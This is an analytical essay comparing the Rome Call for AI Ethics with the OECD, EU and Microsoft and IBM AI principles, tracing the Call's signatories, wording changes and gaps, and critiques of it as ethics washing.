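# The Rome Call for AI Ethics compared with the OECD, EU and corporate AI principles

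## The Rome Call and the documents it is compared with

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short voluntary statement on how people should design and use artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government signed it the same day. The statement ends with six one-sentence principles. Microsoft and IBM had already published their own principles in 2018. An expert group working for the European Commission published its principles in the spring of 2019, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, followed later that spring. All these texts are soft law, meaning that states or organisations may commit to them but no court enforces them.

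### Paglia, the Academy and Microsoft

Vincenzo Paglia, an Italian archbishop, was president of the Pontifical Academy for Life from 2016 to 2025. He had previously been bishop of Terni and head of the Vatican's council for the family. The Academy, founded in 1994, studies medical and legal questions about the protection of human life. The pope chooses its members, many of whom come from the biomedical sciences.

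The Academy's traditional subjects are abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) records Paglia's explanation, three days before the signing, of how AI was added. Pope Francis had asked the Academy to reflect on new technologies, including robotics and biotechnology. The Academy took up human life in the technological era in 2017, robots in 2019 and AI in 2020. Paglia added that the people directly concerned with the technology had invited the Academy to look at it.

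One of those people was Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. In a Vatican News story reposted by the Catholic Business Journal, Paglia described a meeting at which Smith acknowledged that the boundary between machines and humans was often blurred and asked for the Church's help in defining it. By Paglia's account, Francis took up the concern at once, and the Call was the result. Paglia is an interested party, and he gave this account around the time of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, five years after the event. But reporting from the day of the signing supports the outline. McCormick (2020) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* that Smith had met Francis the year before, that the Academy drafted the document, and that Microsoft hosted the Academy's representatives and gave them feedback as they worked. Microsoft therefore had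 some input into a text it later signed, though McCormick does not report what its comments changed. According to Catholic Focus, an interdisciplinary working group coordinated by the Academy drafted the principles.

The Call has modest standing within the Church. Paglia told the press conference that it was a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed, "not an official text of the Academy." It is also not part of the magisterium, the official teaching of the pope and bishops.

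### The signing and the later signatories

The signing followed a two-day workshop at the Vatican on "the 'good' algorithm". The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), which reproduces the press release from the day, names five first signatories: Paglia for the Academy, Smith for Microsoft, executive vice president John Kelly III for IBM, director-general Qu Dongyu for the FAO, and innovation minister Paola Pisano for the Italian government. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020), a report for Fortune, counts European Union officials among those who signed, but the press release lists Sassoli only as a participant. Pope Francis did not sign either, but Paglia read out a speech he had prepared.

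In April 2021 Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit housed at the Academy, and it has promoted the Call ever since. Organisations can sign the Call, and individuals can endorse it.

Universities were the first large group to follow. Eight from six countries signed at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in October 2022. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* lists Notre Dame, the University of Florida, Chuo University in Japan, the University of Johannesburg, the University of Navarra, Schiller International University, SWPS University in Poland and the Catholic University of Croatia. Deans of public and private universities in Latin America signed after meeting Francis in September 2023.

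Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call on 10 January 2023, signing it at the Vatican alongside Paglia. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), they were Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, who represented Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. In his address to them, *The life and future of a human being must not be left*, Francis (2023) welcomed their wish to bring in the other great world religions.

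That happened in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park in July 2024, at an event the Academy organised with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum and the Chief Rabbinate's commission for interreligious relations. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts sixteen new signatories and eleven world religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith. It then cites a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, and concludes that the Call now represents most people on the planet. That conclusion is too strong, because a religious leader's signature is no evidence that followers have read the Call's six principles on AI or would accept them.

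Before the Hiroshima event, the Holy See Press Office announced that Father Paolo Benanti would present an addendum on generative AI and that it would become an integral part of the Call. Benanti is a Franciscan who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. The organisers also presented a separate Hiroshima Appeal, which urged an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

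Companies and churches have joined one at a time. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, signed in April 2024, as the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) announced. Vatican News (2024) reported the endorsement of Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, about a week later. Around the same time, Paglia collected signatures from India's Catholic bishops, whose bishops' conference was the first to endorse the text. The chipmaker Qualcomm followed in June 2025. Paglia had retired by the time the business software company Salesforce signed in October 2025, and his successor, Renzo Pegoraro, welcomed the company, as the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) records. The most recent names on the foundation's civil society page, dated between October 2025 and January 2026, include a girls' school in Dallas and a Shia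 Muslim association.

The total number of signatories is harder to establish. The Call's home page gave no total in early December 2026. The first signatories, the eight universities, the religious leaders, the three later technology companies and the five latest civil society groups add up to about forty. This is a minimum because it leaves out the Latin American deans and any organisation that joined with less publicity.

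### What the document contains

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long, with an introduction followed by three parts. In the introduction, the *Rome Call* argues that AI could do a great deal of good but that this is not guaranteed, and asks that new technology serve the whole "human family", a phrase from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

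The part on ethics starts from the first article of the Universal Declaration, on the freedom and equal dignity of all human beings. It requires technical progress to include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. It also calls for people to know when they are dealing with a machine. The part on education calls for school curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, lifelong learning that includes the elderly, and AI that helps people with disabilities study and work. The part on rights addresses regulation and singles out facial recognition as posing a higher risk to human rights.

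The six principles come at the end of the part on rights. In the 2020 version, shortened and partly paraphrased, they are:

1. Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
2. Inclusion: the needs of all human beings count, so that everyone can benefit and have the best possible conditions for self-expression and development.
3. Responsibility: "those who design and deploy the use of AI" must act responsibly and transparently.
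4. Impartiality: "do not create or act according to bias", and so safeguard fairness and human dignity.
5. Reliability: systems "must be able to work reliably".
6. Security and privacy: systems "must work securely and respect the privacy of users".

The Call's website now has a shorter version, the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, which renames the third principle "Accountability" and rewords most of the others. Anyone quoting the Call should therefore check which version they are using.

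The six principles of the Rome Call define what it calls "algor-ethics" (now usually spelled "algorethics"), the ethical use of AI with ethics built in from the start of an algorithm's design. Benanti gave the idea a more technical sense at the press conference before the signing. He argued that because machines choose on the basis of numerical values, engineers need a way to express ethical values in numbers and make judgements of good and bad computable. The Call asks for nothing this specific and leaves open how a designer would build the principles in.

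Short principles are easy to agree on, but people may interpret them differently. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, told McCormick that perhaps nobody would disagree with the basic idea of transparency, but that his notion of it and someone else's might be very different. Suppose that a bank's software refuses someone a loan. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why a system gave a result, such as this refusal. Accountability means that an identifiable party, presumably the bank, must answer for the result, justify it and put right any harm. Redress is a way for the applicant to get the decision reviewed and, if it was wrong, remedied, which the bank might not offer even if it explained the refusal clearly.

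### The company, EU and OECD texts

Microsoft and IBM had both published AI principles before they came to Rome. Microsoft set out its principles in January 2018 in a short book, *The Future Computed*, with a foreword by Smith and his colleague Harry Shum. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They describe how Microsoft thinks its own engineers and others should build AI systems. The book also discusses law and employment, for an audience of policymakers and customers. IBM's *Principles for Trust and Transparency*, published in May 2018, are three statements on the purpose of AI, the ownership of data, and transparency, addressed largely to its business clients.

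The EU text is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019. It was written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society whom the European Commission appointed in June 2018. IBM's Francesca Rossi was a member. The group released a draft in December 2018 and revised it after a public consultation. The guidelines are for everyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by AI. They set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, the group's word for openness about how a system works and what it is for. Seven requirements put these principles into practice. They cover human oversight of AI systems, technical robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of a diverse public without discrimination, the well-being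 of society and the environment, and accountability. Organisations can use a list of questions at the end to check their own systems against the requirements. The guidelines are separate from the EU's AI Act, the binding law that followed in 2024.

The OECD AI Principles are part of a formal recommendation that the organisation's council adopted on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines came out. An expert group of more than 50 people did the preparatory work, and governments agreed the final text. The first half of the recommendation contains five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for the organisations and people who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. The principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security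 and safety; and accountability. The second half makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the data and infrastructure that AI needs, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Forty-two countries initially signed up, including Italy, an OECD member. Microsoft, IBM and the Italian government, three of the Rome Call's five first signatories, had therefore each already endorsed another set of AI principles.

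The OECD revised its text in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. It kept the structure of five principles and five recommendations but changed some of the wording. The title of the second principle now includes the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. This revision is the only comparison text later than the Rome Call.

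## The six principles set beside the OECD and EU texts

The Rome Call gives each principle one sentence, while the OECD and EU texts mostly give a paragraph or more, so similar headings can cover very different amounts of content. The table pairs each principle in the Call's 2020 text with its nearest OECD and EU equivalents. The OECD entries follow the 2024 wording of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the EU entries follow the summary of the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

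| Rome Call | OECD principle | EU requirement | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Partly: the OECD adds information for challenging a result, the EU adds traceability |
| Inclusion | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being | Similar aim, but the Call is vaguer |
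| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | No in 2020; closer in the present wording |
| Impartiality | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Similar aim, but the Call rules out all bias |
| Reliability | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Only in part: the Call does not define the word |
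| Security and privacy | Robustness, security and safety; privacy under human rights | Privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety | Mostly, but the Call protects only "users" |

### Transparency and inclusion

The Rome Call's first principle reads "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". This could mean that explainability is a firm rule, or that it is an aim designers will sometimes miss. The OECD and EU texts allow exceptions and state conditions for them. The OECD wants plain information about the data, factors and logic behind a result "where feasible and useful". *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (Gasparotti, 2019), a comparison for the German think tank cep, reports that the EU guidelines ask for explanations as far as possible when a system significantly affects people's lives. Developers may weigh this against any loss of accuracy.

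The Call's preamble, meaning everything before the six principles, goes further than the principle itself. It tentatively raises a "duty of explanation", saying it is essential "to consider" some form of it. The duty would cover a system's purpose and objectives as well as its criteria for deciding. A bank would then have to tell people what it built its lending software to do, such as avoid defaults or maximise profit per customer. The OECD principles contain no such duty, but the EU guidelines do, since their principle of explicability asks developers to communicate a system's purpose.

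The OECD adds that people whom a system adversely affects should get the information they need to challenge its output. The EU guidelines add traceability, keeping records of the data, the process and the decisions so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. The OECD also asks for this, under its accountability principle. The Call mentions traceability once, as a benefit of giving explanations, and does not ask anyone to keep records.

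On the Call's current website, the first principle now reads "AI systems must be understandable to all". Taken literally, this is much more demanding than the 2020 wording, and few machine-learning systems could meet it. The EU version, an explanation adapted to the person concerned, is easier to apply. In the *Hiroshima Addendum*, Religions for Peace Japan's 2024 supplement on generative AI, transparency means instead that users must be able to recognise at once that a machine made an image, a text or a recording.

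Under the Rome Call's principle of inclusion, designers should consider "the needs of all human beings" so that AI benefits everyone and gives each person the best possible conditions for self-expression and development. The OECD principles refer to including underrepresented populations and reducing economic, social and gender inequalities. The EU guidelines call for systems that people can use regardless of disability, and for developers to involve affected people throughout a system's life. All three texts call for widely shared benefits, but it is hard to imagine how a developer would check for "the best possible conditions" in the way they can check whether a blind person is able to use a product.

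The website version of inclusion is narrower than the original. It requires only that systems "must not discriminate against anyone", which nearly repeats the fourth principle. A company that offered a useful medical system only in rich countries might satisfy this wording but not the original, which was about everyone's needs.

### Responsibility and impartiality

The third principle has changed the most. In 2020 it was called "Responsibility", and required those who design and deploy AI to "proceed with responsibility and transparency". This describes how people should behave while they build and use a system, but not who must answer when the system gets something wrong. The website now calls the principle "Accountability" and explains that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does".

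An archived copy of the Rome Call website shows that the new heading and explanation were in place by May 2024. A brochure from the Pontifical Academy for Life, in circulation by October 2024, prints the full 2020 text and then lists the six principles again in their new wording, but the third is still headed "Responsibility". The Hiroshima Addendum uses "Accountability" to mean reliable ways to trace where digital images, video and audio came from, which gives the principle a third meaning in about four years.

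The new wording is closer to the OECD and EU texts because it requires someone to answer for results, but it does not identify who. In the loan case, it could be the software's developer, the bank's board or a junior employee who used the software. The OECD assigns accountability to AI actors according to their roles, and expects them to keep records and manage risks at every stage of a system's life. The EU guidelines call for auditable systems and redress.

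The fourth principle, impartiality, is "do not create or act according to bias". The OECD and EU texts share this aim but qualify the word "bias", with the OECD referring to "harmful bias" and the EU guidelines to "unfair bias". The adjectives matter because much of this software is meant to sort people. A lending system would be useless if it treated people who repay their debts the same as people who do not. The Call's preamble gives some guidance by listing the grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate, taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the list includes property, which a lender can hardly ignore.

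### Reliability, security and privacy

The Call's fifth principle, that systems "must be able to work reliably", only repeats its own heading. Under the EU guidelines, as Gasparotti summarises them, a system should give the same results under the same conditions, resist attacks, tell users how likely mistakes are, and have a fallback such as handing over to a human operator. The OECD wants systems to function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. A developer could turn either text into a list of tests, which would be difficult with the Call.

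The last principle is that systems "must work securely and respect the privacy of users". The word "users" is weak because it can leave out people whom a system affects. When a bank runs software on a loan application, the bank is the user, and the applicant may never see the system. Someone whom a facial recognition camera picks out in a crowd is not a user either, although the Call's preamble singles out that technology as risky. The OECD lists privacy and data protection among the human rights that AI actors should respect, without limiting them to users. Under the EU guidelines, individuals should control the data that others collect about them, and the data must be accurate and relevant. The Call was probably not meant to exclude applicants and passers-by, but a company could read the principle that way.

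### What the six principles leave out

Human oversight is the largest gap in the Call's principles. It is the first of the seven EU requirements, and the EU guidelines describe several forms of it, in which a person can intervene in each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or control whether and when to use it. The OECD asks for "capacity for human agency and oversight" as a safeguard. Neither the Call's principles nor its preamble contains anything comparable, despite the preamble's emphasis on keeping human beings at the centre of innovation.

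The six principles also contain no rule against causing harm. Prevention of harm is one of the four ethical principles in the EU guidelines, and the OECD calls for systems that pose no unreasonable risk to safety or security. The six principles don't mention redress either, while the EU guidelines ask for redress that is adequate and accessible. The OECD asks that people get information for challenging a result but doesn't require anyone to consider the challenge, and without that requirement the information is of little use.

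Finally, the OECD wants mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It added this emphasis in its 2024 revision, too late for the Call to draw on, but the EU guidelines already included the ability to override a system's decisions in 2019. The Hiroshima Addendum, which came two months after the OECD revision, could have added something similar but does not mention oversight or shutdown.

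### What the preamble adds

Some of what the principles lack appears earlier in the Call. The preamble forbids using AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable, and the Call devotes one of its three parts to education. The OECD also covers education, in its recommendations to governments, but mostly as preparation for work: skills for using AI, training throughout working life and support for people who lose their jobs. The Call sets a wider aim for schools, which is to encourage students to work for the good of the community "even when there is no personal benefit". None of the seven EU requirements is about education.

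The Call also states that elderly people should have access to offline services during the digital transition. Neither the OECD recommendation nor the seven EU requirements include this. It is one of the Call's most practical provisions, since a bank or public office could comply by keeping a counter open.

The Call's concern for the planet is less distinctive. Under the EU guidelines, developers should consider the environment, other living beings and future generations, and the OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024. The Call is unusual in mentioning the use of AI for sustainable food systems, which presumably reflects the FAO's role. The OECD is more concrete about jobs. The Call states that technology should support people and not gradually replace them, while the OECD calls for a fair transition that includes social protection for displaced workers.

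It is unclear how much weight the preamble carries. The Call defines algorethics by the six principles alone, and the website now reproduces only one sentence from each of the three parts, omitting the passages on offline services and the duty of explanation.

### A refused loan

Suppose the bank's software refused the loan applicant from the earlier example because her credit file still shows a debt she repaid years ago. She does not know this. Each text would give her something different if the bank had adopted it and kept to it.

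Under the Rome Call she should know that she is dealing with a machine, and the system should in principle be explainable. If the bank also followed the preamble, she could learn the logic of the decision and perhaps the purpose of the software. She might then discover the old debt, but the bank would have no stated duty to look at her case again. The website's wording adds that someone must take responsibility for what the software did, so she would have a person to complain to but still no procedure.

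The OECD text would serve her better. The bank should explain in plain language which data and factors led to the refusal, where this is feasible and useful, and give her the information she needs to dispute it. It should also have kept the records it needs to answer her questions. She could write to the bank with proof that she had repaid the debt, but the text does not specify what the bank should do with her letter.

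The EU guidelines would help her most. The outdated entry would be a failure of data quality, so the bank would be at fault before she complained. The guidelines call for an explanation when a system significantly affects someone's life, as a loan decision can. Staff should be able to override the software, and she should have an accessible way to get the refusal corrected.

None of these is a right she could enforce in court, because all three texts are soft law. She would need legislation for that, and even the legislation was unclear when these texts were new. In April 2019 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported a continuing debate over whether the right to an explanation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied to decisions by autonomous technologies.

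### AI and Faith's critique

*AI and Ethics* is a detailed criticism of the Call by the research director of AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious traditions to bear on AI. The director compared the Call with statements from over 30 other organisations and found it one of the briefer and less explanatory. The director's complaints include that its terms are vague, that its reliability principle is circular, and that it has no accountability clause, no precept against harming people, and no guidance on how to apply its principles.

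The charge of vagueness is fair for most of the principles but somewhat overstated for transparency. The article says the word "explainable" itself needs explaining. The preamble partly explains it by referring to the criteria for decisions, the logic of the algorithm and the system's purpose, but it doesn't clarify reliability in the same way. The newer wording, "AI must be reliable", is if anything vaguer than the old one, and the Addendum only adds the word "robustness".

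The article combines two complaints about accountability, that signatories face no consequences for breaking the principles and that people harmed by a system have no redress. On redress, it quotes the EU guidelines as a better model. The website's new third principle resolves neither complaint, although it uses the word "accountability" and requires a responsible person. The preamble's ban on exploitation partly addresses harm, but it would not cover the woman with the outdated credit file, whom the bank harmed through carelessness rather than exploitation.

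The article compares the principles to the commandment against working on the Sabbath, which does not define work. Rabbis later defined it in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, which lists 39 categories of forbidden labour. This comparison is more favourable to the Call than the rest of the article, because it suggests that a short rule can be a reasonable start if someone goes on to interpret it. The Hiroshima Addendum is an attempt to interpret the principles for generative AI, but it adds only a sentence or two to each.

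### Whether shared words show agreement

The Call was published after many similar documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines, 88 percent of them published after 2016. They found transparency in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered and how to carry it out. For example, companies mostly proposed technical ways to achieve transparency, while data protection offices and non-profits preferred audits.

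The survey's method makes agreement look greater than it is. To count principles, Jobin and colleagues had to group related words. They put "bias" in the same group as "redress", so a text that merely condemns bias counts the same as one that provides a way to appeal. "Security" counts towards non-maleficence. "Responsibility" and "accountability" also share a group, so the change in the Call's third principle would not have altered its score. The survey predates the Call, but by its list of terms the Call's few pages would touch on all of the survey's eleven principles, including dignity and solidarity, even though the Call offers neither human oversight nor redress.

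Later surveys are larger but have the same difficulty. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, reviewed 116 documents and concluded that they shared generic principles but differed sharply on what to do in practice. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, reviewed 200 and found at least 17 recurring principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), which compares several such reviews, mentions another that found 22, and AI and Faith's research director counted more than 40 categories. The number seems to depend heavily on how finely the reviewer divides the principles into categories.

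Most of the 200 guidelines in the review proposed no practical way to implement their principles and did not call for binding law, according to Nanowerk's news report *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*. The EU guidelines are an exception on the first point because they include a checklist.

Some of the agreement is also less independent than it looks. Gasparotti notes that members of the European Commission sat on the OECD's expert group, which suggests that the OECD tried to align its principles with those of its partners. The two groups otherwise differed in membership, with government representatives making up almost half of the OECD's experts and none of the EU's, where industry was the largest bloc at 42 percent. Gasparotti still found no major difference between the two texts, only that the EU's was clearer and more detailed. This is right for the headings,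 and the OECD's 2024 revision has brought the texts closer on safety. But the EU's extra detail includes a way to get a decision corrected, which is what the woman refused a loan needs most.

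## Company principles, and what adopting each text commits anyone to

Someone who is refused a loan benefits from a set of AI principles only if the bank adopts the principles and acts on them. Microsoft and IBM already had their own principles when they signed the Rome Call, so their case is a good test of what signing adds.

### How closely the company principles match the Call

Microsoft's list is the closer match to the Rome Call. In 2017 Microsoft set up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts, which helped write the six principles the company adopted in 2018. The table compares the Call's 2020 text with the one-line versions of those principles on Microsoft's web page *Empowering responsible AI practices*, as archived in January 2025.

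| Microsoft principle | Microsoft's wording, shortened | Rome Call principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems should be understandable | Transparency | The Call has "explainable", and only "in principle" |
| Inclusiveness | Systems should empower everyone and engage people | Inclusion | The Call starts from people's needs |
| Accountability | People should be accountable for systems | Responsibility | The Call does not require anyone to answer for results |
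| Fairness | Systems should treat everyone fairly | Impartiality | The Call names bias and human dignity |
| Reliability and safety | Systems should perform reliably and safely | Reliability | The Call leaves out safety |
| Privacy and security | Systems should be secure and respect privacy | Security and privacy | The Call mentions only the privacy of "users" |

Each of the Rome Call's six principles has a counterpart among Microsoft's, four of them under nearly the same heading. Where the wording differs, Microsoft's is often more demanding, because it includes safety and does not limit privacy to users. The Call's newer website wording, which uses "understandable" and "Accountability", is even closer to Microsoft's.

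IBM has stated that its *Principles for Trust and Transparency* also contain the Call's six principles, but this overstates the overlap. IBM's three principles are that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that technology must be transparent and explainable. They cover transparency and touch on privacy, but inclusion and reliability are hard to find in them. IBM later added five "pillars" (explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy), which are closer to the Call.

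The resemblance raises the question of who wrote the Call. McCormick says the Academy drafted it, with feedback from Microsoft and IBM. *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, a Religion News Service story in Christian Today, credits the draft to the Academy and the Italian government, in collaboration with companies including Microsoft and IBM.

Microsoft's principles came two years before the Call, so the Academy could have borrowed from them. The similarity and the dates do not prove that it did, because these ideas were already widespread by 2019, as the survey by Jobin and colleagues had shown. Only the drafts, with the companies' comments, could show whether the Academy borrowed from Microsoft.

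### What a signature adds

Microsoft and IBM committed to little when they signed the Rome Call. In the text they signed, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. The RenAIssance Foundation now states on the Call's website that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the six principles. This is a much stronger promise, but it is unclear whether the first signatories ever agreed to it.

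The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page also sets conditions for organisations that want to join. They should not have policies incompatible with the principles, and they must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them to partners, report on what they have done, and give the Call visibility. In return, they join a network and the foundation displays their endorsement on its website. For a company that already has similar principles, the new obligations are the reporting and the promotion. Two of the four demands are about spreading the Call, so the foundation seems to care about reach at least as much as compliance.

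At the 2020 ceremony, Paglia argued that joining affected companies' costs and how they develop and distribute products, though the RenAIssance Foundation's press release gives no example. Smith made a more modest claim, telling McCormick that Microsoft's signature "affirms our commitment" to developing AI with a focus on ethics, which suggests that the commitment already existed.

A signature has one advantage over a company's own list, because the company cannot rewrite the signed text alone. Google published its own AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Two of its executives,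 Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a blog post that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

However, the Call would not have prevented this. Its six principles do not ban weapons or surveillance, so a company could drop both pledges and then sign the Call without breaking an explicit rule.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language to gain credit or avoid regulation. The Call faced this charge within days. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the Call's values were already common in corporate programmes, including Microsoft's, and that critics saw such programmes as a way for companies to show that they could police themselves. The article also complained that Microsoft claimed to have cut off significant sales on its ethics committee's advice,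 but outsiders could not tell which technologies it had held back.

Other critics focused on how little the principles specify. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) that technology companies need binding, detailed policies. John Kelly of IBM had told the audience in Rome that his company did not hand its technology to just anyone who would pay. But Kahn pointed out that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police the applications that customers ran on its cloud services.

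There are two replies to the charge. A public promise gives critics a standard to hold a company to, and the Call itself asks for regulation. The Pontifical Academy for Life's text describes legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases" and asks for new forms of it, especially for technologies such as facial recognition. A document meant to keep regulators away would be unlikely to include this.

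The second reply defends the Academy better than it defends the companies. As The Next Web objected, the Call proposes no mechanism for regulation and no restriction on facial recognition. IBM was already calling for "targeted regulation", so it conceded little by signing. The Church has since become more insistent. In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV demands both law and oversight. The first reply is easier to test, because it depends on critics using the Call.

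### Whether critics have used the Call

Neither the Call's text nor the conditions for joining it provide for audits or for removing a signatory. The conditions, unlike the text, include a promise to report, but they do not specify what a report should contain, when it is due or who reads it.

There is little sign of reporting in practice either. The RenAIssance Foundation's account of its work from October 2022 to October 2023 describes a university summit, signings and a paper on AI in migration management, but nothing that signatories changed. The news on the Rome Call home page, which runs to November 2026, consists of events, speeches, partnerships and new signatures. Signatories have also made statements. For the first anniversary, the FAO's director-general declared that his organisation used "ethical AI" and was fully committed to the Call, but these claims are too general to check.

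No one appears to have publicly challenged a signatory under the Call. The clearest opportunity to do so involved Microsoft. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Sources in the unit said it had used the data to find bombing targets in Gaza. Kahn had asked about this kind of customer use in 2020.

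Microsoft's critics relied on standards other than the Rome Call. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter from six organisations that asked the company to re-examine its contracts with Israeli authorities. It cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft publicly endorses, and the company's own policies on responsible AI. That summer, before the Guardian's report, shareholders had filed a proposal asking Microsoft to assess how well it detects and prevents customers' misuse of its products. The proposal, which won 26 percent of the vote, also relies on the UN principles, according to the text in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Neither document mentions the Rome Call.

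The shareholders did not cite the Rome Call, even though an order of Catholic sisters led them. AFSC's *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide* names the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary as lead filer of the proposal, which at least 60 shareholders backed. If Catholic sisters challenging Microsoft over AI did not cite a Vatican text that the company had signed, other critics seem unlikely to. The Call's lack of legal force cannot fully explain the omission, since the UN principles are soft law too. But the UN principles require companies to investigate whether their business contributes to abuses and to act on the findings. Critics can ask whether Microsoft did this, while the Call gives them nothing as definite to ask about.

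An initial review found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft commissioned a second review, and in September 2025 it cut off the unit's access to some services. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from IHRB, an institute that works on business and human rights, adds that senior managers of the Israeli subsidiary later left and that Microsoft France took over its supervision. IHRB attributes these steps to outside journalism and the legal review that followed. The data was stored on servers in Europe, which exposed Microsoft to EU law.

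### Why principles may not be enough

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already given reasons to expect this pattern. His 2019 article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* compares AI ethics with medical ethics, which also works from a few broad principles. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient a duty of care. He also pointed to medicine's long professional tradition, its tested methods for turning principles into practice, and the courts and licensing bodies that can punish doctors. AI developers mostly lack these supports. An engineer who builds a bank's lending software, for example, works for the bank or its supplier and has no comparable duty to the loan applicant.

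It is fair to defend writing principles on the grounds that medicine took a long time to build its institutions and AI ethics has to start somewhere, but this does not show that principles work without the institutions. The evidence since 2019 mostly supports Mittelstadt, including the lack of practical methods in most of the guidelines that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed. Microsoft had principles, an ethics committee, an office for responsible AI and the Rome Call, and it still needed journalists to discover what a customer was doing. A single case can't show that the principles had no effect, though. IHRB judges that Microsoft's eventual response was fairly consistent with its own standards, and those standards may have made it harder for the company to do nothing.

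### Follow-through on the OECD and EU texts

Governments, not companies, adhere to the OECD recommendation, and the OECD expects them to do their utmost to implement it. An OECD committee reports to the organisation's council on their progress, and an online observatory collects national AI policies. The Rome Call has nothing similar. But the OECD monitors what governments do, and would not examine a particular bank's software.

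The EU guidelines were voluntary as well. Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI* describes a pilot phase in which the Commission collected feedback on the guidelines' checklist. The checklist makes the guidelines easier to apply than the Call, but companies assess their own compliance.

The EU text also faced a charge of ethics washing from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the High-Level Expert Group that wrote it. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* recounts how industry representatives, the largest bloc in the group, pressed to have the phrase removed, and the final version contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with some of the unsuccessful drafting, shared his disappointment.

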